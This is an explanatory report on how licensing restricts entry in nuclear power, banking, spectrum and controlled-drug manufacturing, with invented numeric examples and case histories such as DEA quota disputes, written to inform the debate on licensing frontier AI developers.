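# Entry-restricting licenses in nuclear power, banking, spectrum and controlled drugs, and their lessons for AI

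## What it means for a license to restrict entry

A license is a public authority's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Barbers and taxi drivers need one in many places. Nuclear reactor owners, bank founders, mobile phone carriers and morphine makers also need one, and licensing has at times kept willing firms out of each of these four industries. Sometimes a legislature wanted few producers, but more often the number stayed low without anyone having chosen it.

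Some people want governments to license frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, so that safety is checked before any harm occurs. This is why people concerned with AI look to these industries. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) urged policymakers to consider such a regime but warned that an overbroad one could lock in a handful of powerful companies. The older industries offer decades of evidence on how such lock-in happens and how it affects safety.

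### Six forms of restriction

An entry restriction is any rule or cost that keeps a willing and able firm from becoming a producer. The most direct form is a numerical limit, which fixes or caps the number of producers that may hold a license. Under a need test, the number can change, but the authority grants a new license only if someone shows that the market needs another producer.

Trade negotiators have a standard prohibition on both forms. The market-access article of CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, as Lewik reproduces it, rules out limits on the number of service suppliers, whether through quotas, monopolies or an economic needs test. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) bars member states from making permission to provide a service depend on "proof of the existence of an economic need or market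 demand", and from letting competing firms take part in the decision. However, UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, has pointed out that needs tests have no agreed definition.

A conditional standard grants a license to anyone who meets the stated requirements, with no cap on the number of licenses. The number may still be small because obtaining approval costs money. A limit on entry that results from this expense is a cost barrier. UK government guidelines for judging how a policy affects competition cover both caps and cost barriers, since officials must consider whether a measure limits the number of suppliers "directly or indirectly". A survey of regulation theory on FindLaw describes economists' related distinction between structural regulation, such as restrictions on entry, and conduct regulation, such as minimum quality standards. An expensive conditional standard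 fits both categories, because it is written as a rule about conduct but affects the structure of the industry.

Two further forms limit quantities. A holdings cap limits how much of a licensed input, such as spectrum, one firm may hold. A production quota limits how much of a substance one manufacturer, or all manufacturers together, may make.

An invented example shows how much the effects of these rules differ. Ten firms each want to run one plant making a solvent. A plant costs $60 million a year to run, including an ordinary return for its investors, whether it operates at full or half capacity. When all ten plants run at full capacity, each plant's annual output sells for $60 million. Each time the total supply falls by one full plant's output, the price rises enough for a full plant to bring in another $10 million a year. The table applies the rules to this industry one at a time.

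| Rule | Producers | Extra profit per producer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No license | 10 | none |
| Numerical limit of three | 3 | $70 million |
| Need test; the ministry thinks four plants are enough | 4 | $60 million |
| Conditional standard that seven firms can meet | 7 | $30 million |
| Cost barrier of $45 million a year per firm | 5 | $5 million |
| Holdings cap of one quarter of the raw material | 4 to 10 | none, if the raw material is in full use |
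| Production quota of four plants' worth, open to all in equal shares | 8 | none |
| The same quota, assigned to four firms | 4 | $60 million |

The numerical limit and the need test look alike here, but they differ when demand grows. The limit stays at three until somebody changes the rule. The ministry that runs the need test would have to admit a fifth firm once it accepted that four plants were no longer enough, though it may be slow to accept this if the four existing firms supply the figures.

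With the cost barrier, five firms stay because a sixth would reduce sales to $100 million per plant, below the $105 million that each plant costs. Customers pay $110 million for what would otherwise have cost them $60 million, and the producer keeps only $5 million of the difference. The other $45 million goes to lawyers, engineers and testing laboratories. Whether that money is wasted depends on whether the tests make the plants safer.

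Under the quota, total output is limited to four plants' worth of solvent, and a full load sells for $120 million. If the ministry divides the quota among all firms that want to enter, eight firms can just survive on half a load each, and the whole gain is spent on idle capacity. If it gives the same quota to four firms, each earns an extra $60 million. The number of producers therefore depends on how the ministry divides the quota as well as on its size.

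A holdings cap has the opposite effect from the other rules, because it can set a minimum number of producers. Suppose the solvent comes from one brine field, large enough for ten plants, and the state licenses shares of it. Without a cap, one firm could buy every share. If no firm may hold more than a quarter, at least four firms must hold shares for the whole field to be in use.

### License rent and who collects it

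The extra profit in the last column is license rent, the additional profit a license holder earns because others cannot enter. Customers pay it through higher prices. A firm that gets its license free can collect this rent by operating or by selling the license. If the three solvent firms could sell their licenses, each license would fetch about $700 million at a 10 percent discount rate. The buyer would then earn no more than an ordinary return, and would still lose most of the $700 million if the state began to license everyone who applied. Buyers who never earned extra profit from a restriction may therefore defend it as hard as the firms that did.

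A government that restricts entry can decide who collects the rent. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gives the example of American quotas on imported oil, which he estimated cost the country $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. A tariff could have kept oil out while the treasury collected the rent. The government instead gave the quotas to refiners, on terms that favored small ones. In the second half of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

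Congress eventually chose to recover some of the rent from radio spectrum licenses for the public. It had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) choose among rival applicants by lottery, which gave the rent to the winner. It then replaced lotteries with auctions for most licenses, with the stated aim, in the U.S. Code, of recovering part of the spectrum's value for the public and avoiding "unjust enrichment". *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) notes that workers can also get a share of the profits from protective regulation through collective bargaining. Rent may also have a use in banking, where a bank with a valuable charter has more to lose by failing. Its charter value is the present value of the future profits it would forfeit if it failed.

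### Two accounts of why licenses exist

On the public-interest account, governments license because the public wants market failures corrected. Texas Politics' *Public Interest Theory and Market Failure* gives the usual examples: natural monopolies, where fixed costs are so great that only one supplier makes sense, and external costs. An external cost falls on people outside the transaction, such as a reactor's neighbors. Compensation after an accident may come too late or exceed the firm's assets, so supporters of this view want an authority to check a firm's competence, equipment and money before it starts. They can also argue for limiting the number of firms, because an inspector with five sites can visit each more often than an inspector with fifty, and a firm with secure profits can afford to spend on safety. They would then treat higher prices as the cost of achieving a social goal.

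Defenders of this account have an explanation for regulation that turns out badly. As Posner, who did not share their view, described it, legislators create an agency for honest purposes, but officials then mismanage it, or the legislators give it a task that nobody could perform, such as measuring a utility's true costs. Meanwhile, the legislators turn to other problems and supervise the agency less closely.

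Stigler thought it was a mistake to explain regulation by these purposes. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He argued that an industry with enough influence to win favors from the state often asks for control over entry instead of cash because a cash subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing firms would have to share it with them.

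A restriction that costs each household a few dollars a year is not worth any household's time to fight or even learn about, while the firms that gain from it will reward a political party with votes and resources. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and he gave examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had used its power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. The number of licensed interstate motor carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight that trucks hauled grew immensely. None of this required corrupt officials. Stigler thought the Interstate Commerce Commission was doing its normal job when it favored railroads, much as a grocery chain is when it sells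 groceries.

Capture, the idea that regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, is older and looser than Stigler's theory. In the version Posner took from political science, an agency starts out sound and comes to serve the industry over time. In Stigler's theory, the industry may have wanted the agency from the beginning, and another group, such as customers, may be the one that benefits. Posner thought Stigler's theory was the most promising available, but "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". He also objected that it did not allow for institutions, such as independent courts, that a society sets up to resist interest groups.

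Stigler had thin statistical evidence for his theory that industries can obtain protection through regulation. When he tried to explain the dates at which states licensed various occupations, more than half of his coefficients were insignificant, and he claimed only a "modicum" of support from his comparison across occupations. The theory also does not easily explain why so many industries later lost their protection at once. As ProMarket observed, much American regulation of entry and prices, in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications, disappeared during the 1970s and early 1980s.

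The accounts differ on the purpose of licensing, which is difficult to observe, but they also imply different results. If licensing protects the public, a small group of licensed producers should be safer than a larger group would have been. If it protects the producers, prices should be high and entry should stay restricted after the danger has passed. Both can be true of the same license, because a rule that legislators adopt for safety still creates rent, and the firms that collect the rent then have a reason to keep the rule.

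### The four regimes

Nobody may build, own or run a reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under the atomic energy chapter of the U.S. Code, the commission must issue commercial licenses "on a nonexclusive basis" to applicants who can meet its safety standards, will share technical data, and have a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material they consume. A license lasts at most forty years and is renewable. Foreign-controlled companies cannot hold one, but other applicants can if they meet the conditions, so any restriction on their entry most likely comes from the cost of approval.

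A bank charter permits a company to operate as a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, charters national banks, and the states charter others. Under the 2026 Code of Federal Regulations, the OCC applies a conditional standard: it examines management, capital, expected profits and safety, and does not limit the number of banks. Its officials once applied something close to a need test. According to *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*, an old guide for applicants, an examiner would visit the town and consider whether it needed more banking facilities. By 2008 the OCC had rejected that approach, and that year's code included a statement that its policy was not to protect existing banks from "healthy competition". The code no longer includes that statement, but organizers must still present a stronger plan where competition is intense. Deposit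 insurance requires separate approval from the FDIC, which must weigh seven factors. One is the "convenience and needs of the community", which a strict official could treat as a need test.

An FCC radio spectrum license allows its holder to transmit on stated frequencies for a set term, with no right to them afterwards. The FCC grants a license if it finds that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Strong transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so the FCC divides each band into a limited number of licenses. Congress also told the FCC to avoid "excessive concentration of licenses" when it designs auctions, and one way to do that is to cap each licensee's holdings.

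The Attorney General registers manufacturers of controlled drugs through the Drug Enforcement Administration. Registration permits a firm to make named substances, and a production quota limits how much it can make of those in Schedules I and II, the most tightly controlled. This is the only one of the four bodies of law that refers to limiting the number of manufacturers. In the U.S. Code, Congress refers to confining bulk manufacture "to a number of establishments" but doesn't give the number.

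### Three questions for each case

A market may have few producers because the license keeps firms out or because there are too few customers. A country that orders no reactors, for example, will have few reactor builders under any licensing law. Counting producers is therefore not enough to show that a license restricted entry. That requires finding firms that wanted to enter and could have sold their product, and then tracing what stopped them.

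A restriction on entry can erode when a legislature repeals it, an agency stops enforcing it, or a new technology lets firms do the same business without the license. It can also remain legally in force while the industry it covers changes.

The hardest question to answer is whether fewer producers behaved more safely. Answering it requires comparing them with a larger group doing the same work, and the historical record seldom contains one. Accident totals can also mislead, because three solvent plants will probably have fewer accidents than ten even if each plant is just as dangerous as before. The useful figure is the accident rate per plant or per ton of solvent.

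## Controlled drugs: a legal limit on manufacturers and quotas on output

Congress told the government to limit the number of bulk manufacturers of Schedule I and II drugs. These firms make a drug's active ingredient by the kilogram before other firms press it into tablets or fill vials with it. Schedule I contains drugs, such as heroin and LSD, that the government considers prone to abuse and without accepted medical use. Schedule II drugs, such as morphine, oxycodone and the main stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), have medical uses but carry a high risk of abuse and dependence. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law-enforcement agency in the Justice Department, applies the limit. Its aim is to prevent diversion, the movement of legally made drugs into illegal channels.

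### A limit with no number in it

Under section 823(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the government registers a bulk manufacturer only if it finds that registration is consistent with the public interest and the country's treaty obligations. It must weigh six factors, most of them unsurprising, such as the applicant's criminal record, experience and compliance with state law. Under the first, which is unusual, the government is to prevent diversion by limiting importers and bulk manufacturers to "a number of establishments which can produce an adequate and uninterrupted supply" under "adequately competitive conditions".

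Having fewer factories gives thieves fewer places to steal drugs from, but Congress also wanted competition, which usually requires more factories. Congress left the DEA to find a number that satisfied both aims.

Manufacturers of less dangerous drugs, in Schedules III to V, face no such clause. The government must register them unless it finds that doing so would be inconsistent with the public interest, whereas an applicant to make morphine must show that registration would be consistent with it.

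One can read the clause as a need test. The DEA would ask whether existing manufacturers can supply the country and whether they compete adequately. If both are true, it would reject a new applicant, however good its security.

The DEA's regulation supports a looser reading, based on security. As reproduced in FindLaw's *Application for bulk manufacture of Schedule I and II substances*, it says the agency "shall not be required to limit the number of manufacturers" below what effective controls against diversion allow, solely because fewer firms could supply the market. Under this reading, the DEA could register an applicant even if nobody needed its output, provided that the agency could still prevent diversion.

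A hypothetical painkiller shows how the two readings differ. Patients need 90 tons of it a year and one plant can make 50, so two plants can supply enough. DEA officials believe that two firms would avoid undercutting each other and that adequate competition takes three. DEA inspectors can closely monitor up to seven plants. The need test would limit the DEA to three manufacturers, so it would reject a fourth applicant, even one with a perfect vault. The security reading would allow up to seven. If the DEA checks each applicant's vault but never counts the plants, there is no upper limit, and the clause becomes a conditional standard.

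The words "shall not be required" also leave the DEA free to stop at three, and officials have used this freedom. In a case about marijuana growers, an administrative law judge found agency precedent both for considering whether competition was adequate and for ignoring it.

### One grower for forty years

That case began with a monopoly. The University of Mississippi started growing marijuana for American researchers in 1968 under a federal contract. The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) came to manage the contract, and scientists who wanted to study the plant had to get it through NIDA.

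Lyle Craker, an expert on medicinal plants in Amherst, Massachusetts, applied to become a second grower. His sponsor, the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), complained that NIDA's marijuana was scarce and of poor quality. MAPS also objected that NIDA could supply marijuana for research but not for prescription, so a company that paid for years of clinical trials would have no product to sell afterwards.

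In December 2004 the DEA proposed to refuse him. It argued that it had to limit growers to the number that could provide an adequate supply, and that Mississippi had provided one for 36 years (Federal Register, 2009). Researchers had won approval for eleven clinical trials of smoked marijuana since 2000, with almost 500 subjects, so the DEA saw no shortage. If Craker's university wanted to grow marijuana, it could bid for the next NIDA contract.

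The DEA also relied on the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the 1961 treaty in which governments agreed to control the supply of narcotics. The DEA read the treaty as requiring the United States to limit research marijuana to the one source the government oversaw.

Mary Ellen Bittner, the administrative law judge, heard evidence in 2005 and recommended in February 2007 that the DEA grant the application. She found that Craker met the test under both readings of the law. The risk of diversion was minimal, since he would send marijuana only to researchers who held a DEA registration and federal approval for their work. She found the quality of Mississippi's marijuana generally adequate but the supply inadequate, because NIDA had refused some researchers who had both permissions. She also found competition inadequate, because a chance to bid for NIDA's contract did not help a scientist whom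 NIDA had turned down. The contract also required the grower to analyze marijuana that police had seized, which a capable grower might be unable to do.

Bittner also rejected the treaty argument, but with less confidence. The treaty calls for a government monopoly on wholesale trade and stocks. She thought research marijuana fell under its exceptions for medicinal supplies and special stocks, though she admitted that the point was "not entirely clear".

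In January 2009 the DEA overruled her on the treaty and on the public interest, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

This is an unusually clear case of entry restriction. Craker was willing to supply researchers who could not get what they wanted, and the license requirement prevented him. The safety case for keeping him out was weak if Bittner was right about the risk of theft. The government's main suggestion to the contrary was that the director of MAPS would decide who received the crop, and Bittner answered that the director would never physically hold it.

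The monopoly then ended in stages, mostly because officials changed how they read the law. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would accept applications from additional growers. Applicants waited for years, partly because Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2018 that the treaty obliged the DEA to buy the crops itself. A December 2020 rule provided for those purchases, and the DEA began to register new growers in 2021. Congress has since set deadlines for the agency. When the DEA invites more growers of research marijuana, it has 60 days to approve a complete application or ask for more information, and 30 days to decide once it receives that information. It must explain any refusal in writing.

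In April 2026 the government went much further, moving state-licensed medical marijuana and approved medicines containing marijuana to Schedule III while leaving other marijuana in Schedule I, FDA Law Blog reported. Forty states allow medical marijuana, and the order gave their licensees a fast route to federal registration. The DEA must now register them unless registration would conflict with the public interest or the treaty, according to the law firm Duane Morris' summary, *Relief Finally DEA Issues Order Expediting Cannabis Rescheduling Schedule III*.

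The DEA satisfies the treaty by briefly owning each registered manufacturer's crop. The manufacturer sets a nominal price and stores the crop where the DEA has access, and the agency buys it and sells it back for that price plus a fee, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains. In 2004 the DEA had treated the same treaty as a reason for having one source. Compliance now requires only some paperwork and a fee from each grower, which suggests that the treaty never dictated the number of growers.

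### Existing manufacturers as objectors

Outside marijuana, most opposition to new manufacturers has come from firms already in the business. When a firm applies to make a Schedule I or II drug in bulk, the regulation requires the DEA to publish a notice and mail a copy to every registered bulk manufacturer of that drug. These manufacturers have 60 days to object. European law on services forbids competitors from taking part in licensing decisions in this way.

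Some objectors have gone to court. In *MD Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (1998), a maker of methylphenidate, the stimulant in Ritalin, challenged the registration of a rival, Mallinckrodt. In *Penick v. DEA* (2007), a firm challenged the registration of a competing importer of narcotic raw materials, the opium and poppy extracts used to make many painkillers. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the DEA both times. Courts have therefore not given existing manufacturers a veto, but an objection can take a long time to resolve.

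In October 2006 Lannett, a generic drug company in Philadelphia, applied to import capsules of synthetic THC, the main psychoactive compound in marijuana. It planned to test them against Marinol, the brand-name version, and then ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a generic. Two registered THC manufacturers, Rhodes Technologies and Mallinckrodt, objected. Mallinckrodt argued that imports were unnecessary because Marinol was already in sufficient supply. This is a plain example of the need test, with the existence of the product Lannett hoped to compete with used as a reason to keep Lannett out.

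Congress allows such imports on either of two grounds relevant here: domestic competition is inadequate and registering more American manufacturers would not fix it, or the importer wants limited quantities exclusively for research. Lannett's rivals had a right to a hearing only if the case fell under the competition ground. Lannett and the government both asked the judge to dismiss the case, but in May 2008 she refused and went ahead with a hearing.

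The DEA's administrator did not rule until November 2012. She accepted that testing a generic counted as research but wanted a better justification for 300,000 capsules. Lannett cut its request to 10,000 capsules of each of three strengths and then to 7,000. The agency approved the smaller request in October 2013, seven years after Lannett applied (DEA, *Lannett Company, Inc.; Grant of Registration To Import Schedule I Substance*, 2013). By then the objectors had stopped responding. Lannett was allowed to import the capsules only for testing, not for sale.

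The objections caused only part of the delay, since the DEA itself took years to rule and disputed Lannett's quantities. But an existing manufacturer can gain from objecting even if it loses the case, because it keeps collecting license rent while its rival is in hearings.

The top of the opioid supply chain remains small. DEA's *Management of Quotas for Controlled Substances and List I Chemicals* (2023) reports that fewer than ten firms had permission to procure narcotic raw materials, all of which the United States imports. Some of this concentration would probably exist without the licensing law, because few firms want to process poppy extract, but the lawsuits show that at least some wanted to enter.

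### How quotas divide the national total

A registered manufacturer also needs a quota, and the permitted amount passes through several hands:

1. The FDA estimates the country's needs for medicine, research and reserve stocks each year. Speakers at a meeting of the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that supports the FDA, described how the agency sends this estimate to the DEA.
2. The DEA sets an aggregate production quota, a national ceiling on the weight of each substance that manufacturers may make that year. It also takes account of past sales, stocks, exports and diversion. Its deadline is September 1 of the year before.
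3. Each plant that makes an active ingredient gets a manufacturing quota. Together, these quotas cannot exceed the national ceiling. The DEA is supposed to issue them by December 1.
4. Each plant that turns the ingredient into medicine gets a procurement quota, which limits how much it may buy. Its supplier must obtain certification of that quota when an order comes in.

One plant may need both kinds of quota. *Bound by Quota* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a plant that makes the painkiller hydromorphone from a poppy compound called oripavine, which needs a procurement quota for the oripavine and a manufacturing quota for the hydromorphone. The DEA also splits these quotas by purpose, such as commercial sale, product development and packaging, and now separates exports from domestic use. Even before the newest splits, the DEA made about 4,000 decisions a year about individual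 plants.

The DEA has published a formula for manufacturers that work with narcotic raw materials. It takes the firm's expected net disposals, which are roughly its sales, adds an allowance for stock, and subtracts the stock that the firm already has:

quota = (1 + allowance) × expected sales − existing stock

The 2023 rule reduced the allowance from 50 percent to 40 percent for manufacturing quotas. For procurement quotas, it is now 35 percent, or 50 percent for injectable drugs. The example below applies the formula to an invented drug whose makers sell 1,000 kilograms of ingredient a year. Alder and Birch make the ingredient, and Cedar is one of the firms that press it into tablets.

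| Firm | Expected sales or use | Existing stock | Calculation | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 600 kg | 150 kg | 1.40 × 600 − 150 | 690 kg to make |
| Birch | 400 kg | 100 kg | 1.40 × 400 − 100 | 460 kg to make |
| Cedar | 300 kg | 45 kg | 1.35 × 300 − 45 | 360 kg to buy |

Suppose the DEA sets the national ceiling at 1,150 kilograms, exactly what Alder and Birch can make between them. Dogwood, a new ingredient maker, then wins its registration after the 60-day objection period. It expects to sell 200 kilograms and has no stock, so it needs a quota of 280 kilograms, but Alder and Birch already take up the whole ceiling.

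The DEA could give Dogwood a quota without raising the ceiling. If it believes that Dogwood will take 120 kilograms of sales from Alder and 80 from Birch, the formula cuts their quotas to 522 and 348 kilograms, and with Dogwood's 280 the total is still 1,150. But officials would have to accept a forecast from a firm with no sales and cut the quotas of two firms with long records. If they doubt the forecast and give Dogwood only 50 kilograms, it can sell no more than that, which will seem to confirm their doubts. A newcomer can therefore pass the test for registration and still be shut out of the business.

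A new tablet maker faces similar barriers. It needs its own registration and a procurement quota before any supplier can sell it the ingredient, and it also needs FDA approval for the finished medicine.

### Oxycodone: a ceiling that followed sales

Oxycodone is the strongest evidence that the quota system is not good at limiting total output, even though it ought to be. The Justice Department's Inspector General reported in 2019 that the DEA had raised the national quota for the painkiller roughly fourfold between 2002 and 2013. Opioid overdose deaths were rising over the same period, and the DEA did not cut the quota substantially until 2017.

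How the DEA calculated quotas helps to explain this. Until 2018, its regulation listed the factors to consider as sales, sales trends, stocks, demand and anything else that seemed relevant. Tablets that a careless or corrupt doctor prescribed to a dealer counted as sales like any others. More diversion could therefore raise sales, which supported a higher quota the next year.

In 2018 the DEA added the extent of diversion, along with information from health agencies and the states, to the factors it considers when setting quotas. It explained in *Controlled Substances Quotas* that rules dating from 1971 needed updating to reflect changes in manufacturing and drug abuse. It also argued that legal pills were important to the opioid epidemic. Almost 3.4 million Americans had misused prescription painkillers in a single month of 2016, and roughly three quarters of heroin users had misused prescription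 opioids first, although the great majority of people who misuse such pills never move on to heroin.

In the same document, the DEA acknowledges that its reliable figures for diversion came from individual tablet makers, whose shipments it compared with completed enforcement cases, and that it did not measure diversion that way for the national total. When one commenter asked for numbers on how much earlier quota cuts had reduced diversion, the agency described its methods and plans but gave no numbers. It credited a decline in some opioid prescriptions since 2014 to government measures such as prescription databases, enforcement and new medical guidelines.

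Opioid makers facing lawsuits over the epidemic defended themselves by pointing out that the DEA had authorized their production and that doctors had written the prescriptions. When the DEA later proposed to tighten the quota rules, companies and other commenters said it should exhaust other ways of stopping illegitimate sales before using quotas, and should treat forms of a drug that people seldom abuse, such as hospital injections, more leniently than tablets.

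Both accounts are partly persuasive. The manufacturers could not lawfully have made the extra oxycodone without the DEA's permission, so the government shares responsibility for the quantity. But a quota is a maximum, and companies did not have to sell up to it. The episode also shows the limits of confining production to a few secure factories. Vaults and inspections protect against theft from the plant, but much of the oxycodone left the legal system later, through prescriptions and family medicine cabinets. In the following years, the deaths came increasingly from illicit fentanyl, which its makers synthesize without a license.

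Congress responded in October 2018 with an act requiring the DEA to estimate diversion of five opioids, including oxycodone and fentanyl, and to make "appropriate quota reductions". The DEA notes that the act does not require increases. The hearing rules also favor lower quotas. A state that considers a quota excessive can object and obtain a hearing if there is a factual dispute. Sixty people requested a public hearing on the 2026 quotas, many so that patients could testify. The DEA declined, noting that none of the requests came from a state.

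### Stimulants: a ceiling with little slack

After missing the rise in opioid use, the DEA faced complaints that its quotas were too low. The FDA has listed ADHD stimulants as in shortage since 2022 and morphine injections since 2017, according to Brookings' *Bound by quota*, a summary of Wosińska and Graham's paper.

The government says its quotas were large enough. In a joint letter of August 2023, the FDA and the DEA wrote that amphetamine manufacturers had sold only about 70 percent of their allotted quota in 2022 and could have made about a billion more doses. The DEA blames shortages on quality problems, processing delays, supply disruptions and discontinued products. It has no power to order a manufacturer to make a particular medicine. It adds that injectable opioids use less than 5 percent of the relevant national quotas, so raising those quotas would usually not help hospitals.

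The trade publication Citeline's *Relying On Perfection In An Imperfect World* reported manufacturers' complaints that the allocation is too rigid. Wosińska and Graham, who study drug shortages and are not manufacturers, make the most detailed version of this argument. They argue that the system's complexity and the DEA's delays leave firms unable to use the quota they receive. If they are right, the unused 30 percent is poor evidence that quotas were harmless.

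The invented drug shows how both sides can be right about the same numbers. If equipment at Alder's plant fails in March, Alder still holds 690 kilograms of quota, 60 percent of the national total, and most of it will go unused. Birch has spare machines and eager customers, but it cannot make more than its 460 kilograms until the DEA changes the allocation. At the end of the year, an official could truthfully report that manufacturers had left much of the quota unused, even though patients had gone without the drug.

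When a manufacturer asks for more quota to relieve a shortage, the DEA must by law either grant the amount or explain in writing why it is unnecessary. The agency can act quickly, as in April 2020, when it raised quotas for several injectable drugs about ten weeks after the government declared a public health emergency over COVID-19. But production still takes months after a quota is raised. Wosińska and Graham estimate that a batch of active ingredient takes three to four months to make, and tablets then take from several weeks to a few months more. Injectables often take more than six months in total.

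Stocks are supposed to cover such gaps, but the DEA limits those too. It allows tablet makers a stock of 35 percent of annual use, or about four months' supply. For injectables the allowance is 50 percent, or six months' supply, but a batch often takes longer than that. If a firm's stocks rise above 65 percent of expected annual sales for injectables, or 50 percent for other medicines, the DEA suspends its procurement quota. This is meant to prevent stockpiles that could be diverted to illegal use, and a stockpile large enough to cover a long breakdown would also be worth stealing.

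Late quotas reduce this margin further. The DEA published the final 2024 quotas on January 3, 2024, and Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?* notes that drug shortages reached record levels in the following months. The timing suggests that the delay contributed, but the record total included many drugs without quotas, so it cannot show how much.

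The harm also differs between drugs. According to Wosińska and Graham, a sizable share of stimulant use is inappropriate, so patients and other users compete for the same fixed quantity. Lowering the quota does not ensure that patients get the drugs. Injectable drugs used in hospitals are rarely diverted, so tight controls on them prevent less abuse but leave hospitals just as vulnerable when a production line breaks down.

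Having few manufacturers makes these breakdowns worse, because each plant accounts for more of the supply. The DEA lists approving new competitors and imports among the possible remedies for a shortage. Both are slow, because a newcomer must obtain a registration, give its rivals a chance to object, and then ask for a quota.

### The quotas in 2026

The DEA finalized its 2026 quotas four months after the September 1 deadline. It proposed them on November 28, 2025, allowed 15 days for comments, received 5,044, and signed the final order on December 31. It attributed the short comment period partly to the government shutdown, which began on October 1, a month after the final quotas were due. The table gives some national ceilings from the DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026), rounded to the nearest kilogram. Where the DEA separates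 material for sale from material that manufacturers will convert into another drug, the table gives the amount for sale.

| Substance | 2026 national quota |
|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 58,283 kg |
| Lisdexamfetamine | 51,291 kg |
| Oxycodone | 50,238 kg |
| Hydrocodone | 26,978 kg |
| d-Amphetamine | 26,450 kg |
| d,l-Amphetamine | 24,234 kg |
| Morphine | 23,000 kg |
| Marijuana | 6,675 kg |
| Hydromorphone | 1,949 kg |
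| Fentanyl | 731 kg |
| Psilocybin | 50 kg |

The DEA had proposed to cut the quotas for several opioids from their 2025 levels after medical use of the drugs fell by an average of 10.56 percent in 2024, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Caps 2026 Drug Production*. Patients wrote that they already had to visit several pharmacies to fill a prescription. The DEA replied that the FDA listed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone, and pointed to problems outside its control. Some comments may have had an effect, since the final quotas for morphine, lisdexamfetamine and d,l-amphetamine were higher than proposed.

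A dispute over Adderall shows how hard it can be for patients to tell whether a quota is at fault. The medicine contains two mirror-image forms of amphetamine, in a ratio of three parts d-form to one part l-form. Patients complained that the DEA gave manufacturers equal amounts of each form, which would make the correct mixture impossible. The DEA denied this. Manufacturers ask for d-amphetamine and for d,l-amphetamine, which is half of each form. Combining one kilogram of each ingredient gives 1.5 kilograms of the d-form and 0.5 kilograms of the l-form, which is the right ratio. The two quotas in the table are of similar size, which supports the DEA's answer, at least for the national totals.

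The DEA was still changing its 2026 quotas in late November, when it adjusted the limits for some cannabis and psychedelic compounds with five weeks left to use them (Angell, 2026, *DEA Adjusts Cannabis-Related And Psychedelic Drug Production Quotas For 2026*). It had also promised separate limits for the medical marijuana that the government moved to Schedule III, and its restrictions on medical marijuana businesses were by then facing a third lawsuit. The DEA did not publish its proposed 2027 quotas, which included large increases for some psychedelics, until November (Angell, 2026, *DEA Boosts Psychedelic Production Quotas For 2027*), so it had missed the September deadline again.

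To predict shortages, the DEA proposed in May 2026 to collect more data on manufacturers' production cycles and divide several kinds of quota further. In *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, a letter published by Brookings (2026), Wosińska and Graham (2026) objected that this would add to the complexity they considered the main problem. They argued that the DEA already had plenty of information and was slow to act on it. In September, in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, Wosińska urged Congress to move the quotas to the FDA. Health officials would presumably worry more than the DEA does about patients who go without medicine. They would also have to set a ceiling for drugs like oxycodone, using sales figures that include the pills people misuse.

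## Licensing cost as a barrier: US reactor vendors, 1965–1990

No American law has ever limited how many companies may sell nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), licensed plants that met set conditions. In the 1960s, at least six companies sold reactors or offered to. Four remained in 1984, and only two established vendors of large reactors remain today.

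Many people in the nuclear industry blame the vendors' exit on the cost of getting plants approved, which would make licensing a cost barrier. But growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive in the same years, and either could have driven vendors out even under a lenient regulator.

### Two permissions for every plant

The vendor did not hold the license. A utility bought the reactor and its steam equipment from a vendor, usually hired an engineering firm to design the rest of the plant, and applied for permission to build it. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, describe the steps. The utility first needed a construction permit. It then built until the design was final, applied for an operating license, and tested the plant under that license before running it commercially at full power. (The NRC later added a procedure that combines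 the two permissions.)

A utility therefore spent much of the money before it knew the terms on which it could operate. Rule changes during construction were a greater problem than the wait for a construction permit. The AEC said in 1974 that it had cut that wait to 19 months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that regulators had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The new guides often applied to unfinished plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out completed work.

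Two events brought especially large changes to licensing. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a court ruled that the AEC had to apply a new environmental law much more broadly. The AEC's revised rules affected 88 reactors then in permitting, construction or licensing. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for ten months and began to require an approved evacuation plan before licensing a plant.

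Some of the resulting costs arose once per design. If the regulator wanted better emergency cooling, a vendor had to redo its analysis and change its design, however many reactors it had sold. Other costs arose at every plant, because each utility applied separately and had its own hearings, inspections and rework. Paperwork also raised the price of small parts. One supplier told the Office of Technology Assessment that a valve that normally sold for about $300 cost $4,000 with a nuclear quality certificate (*Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, 1984). The NRC did not specifically require that certificate, although some states did.

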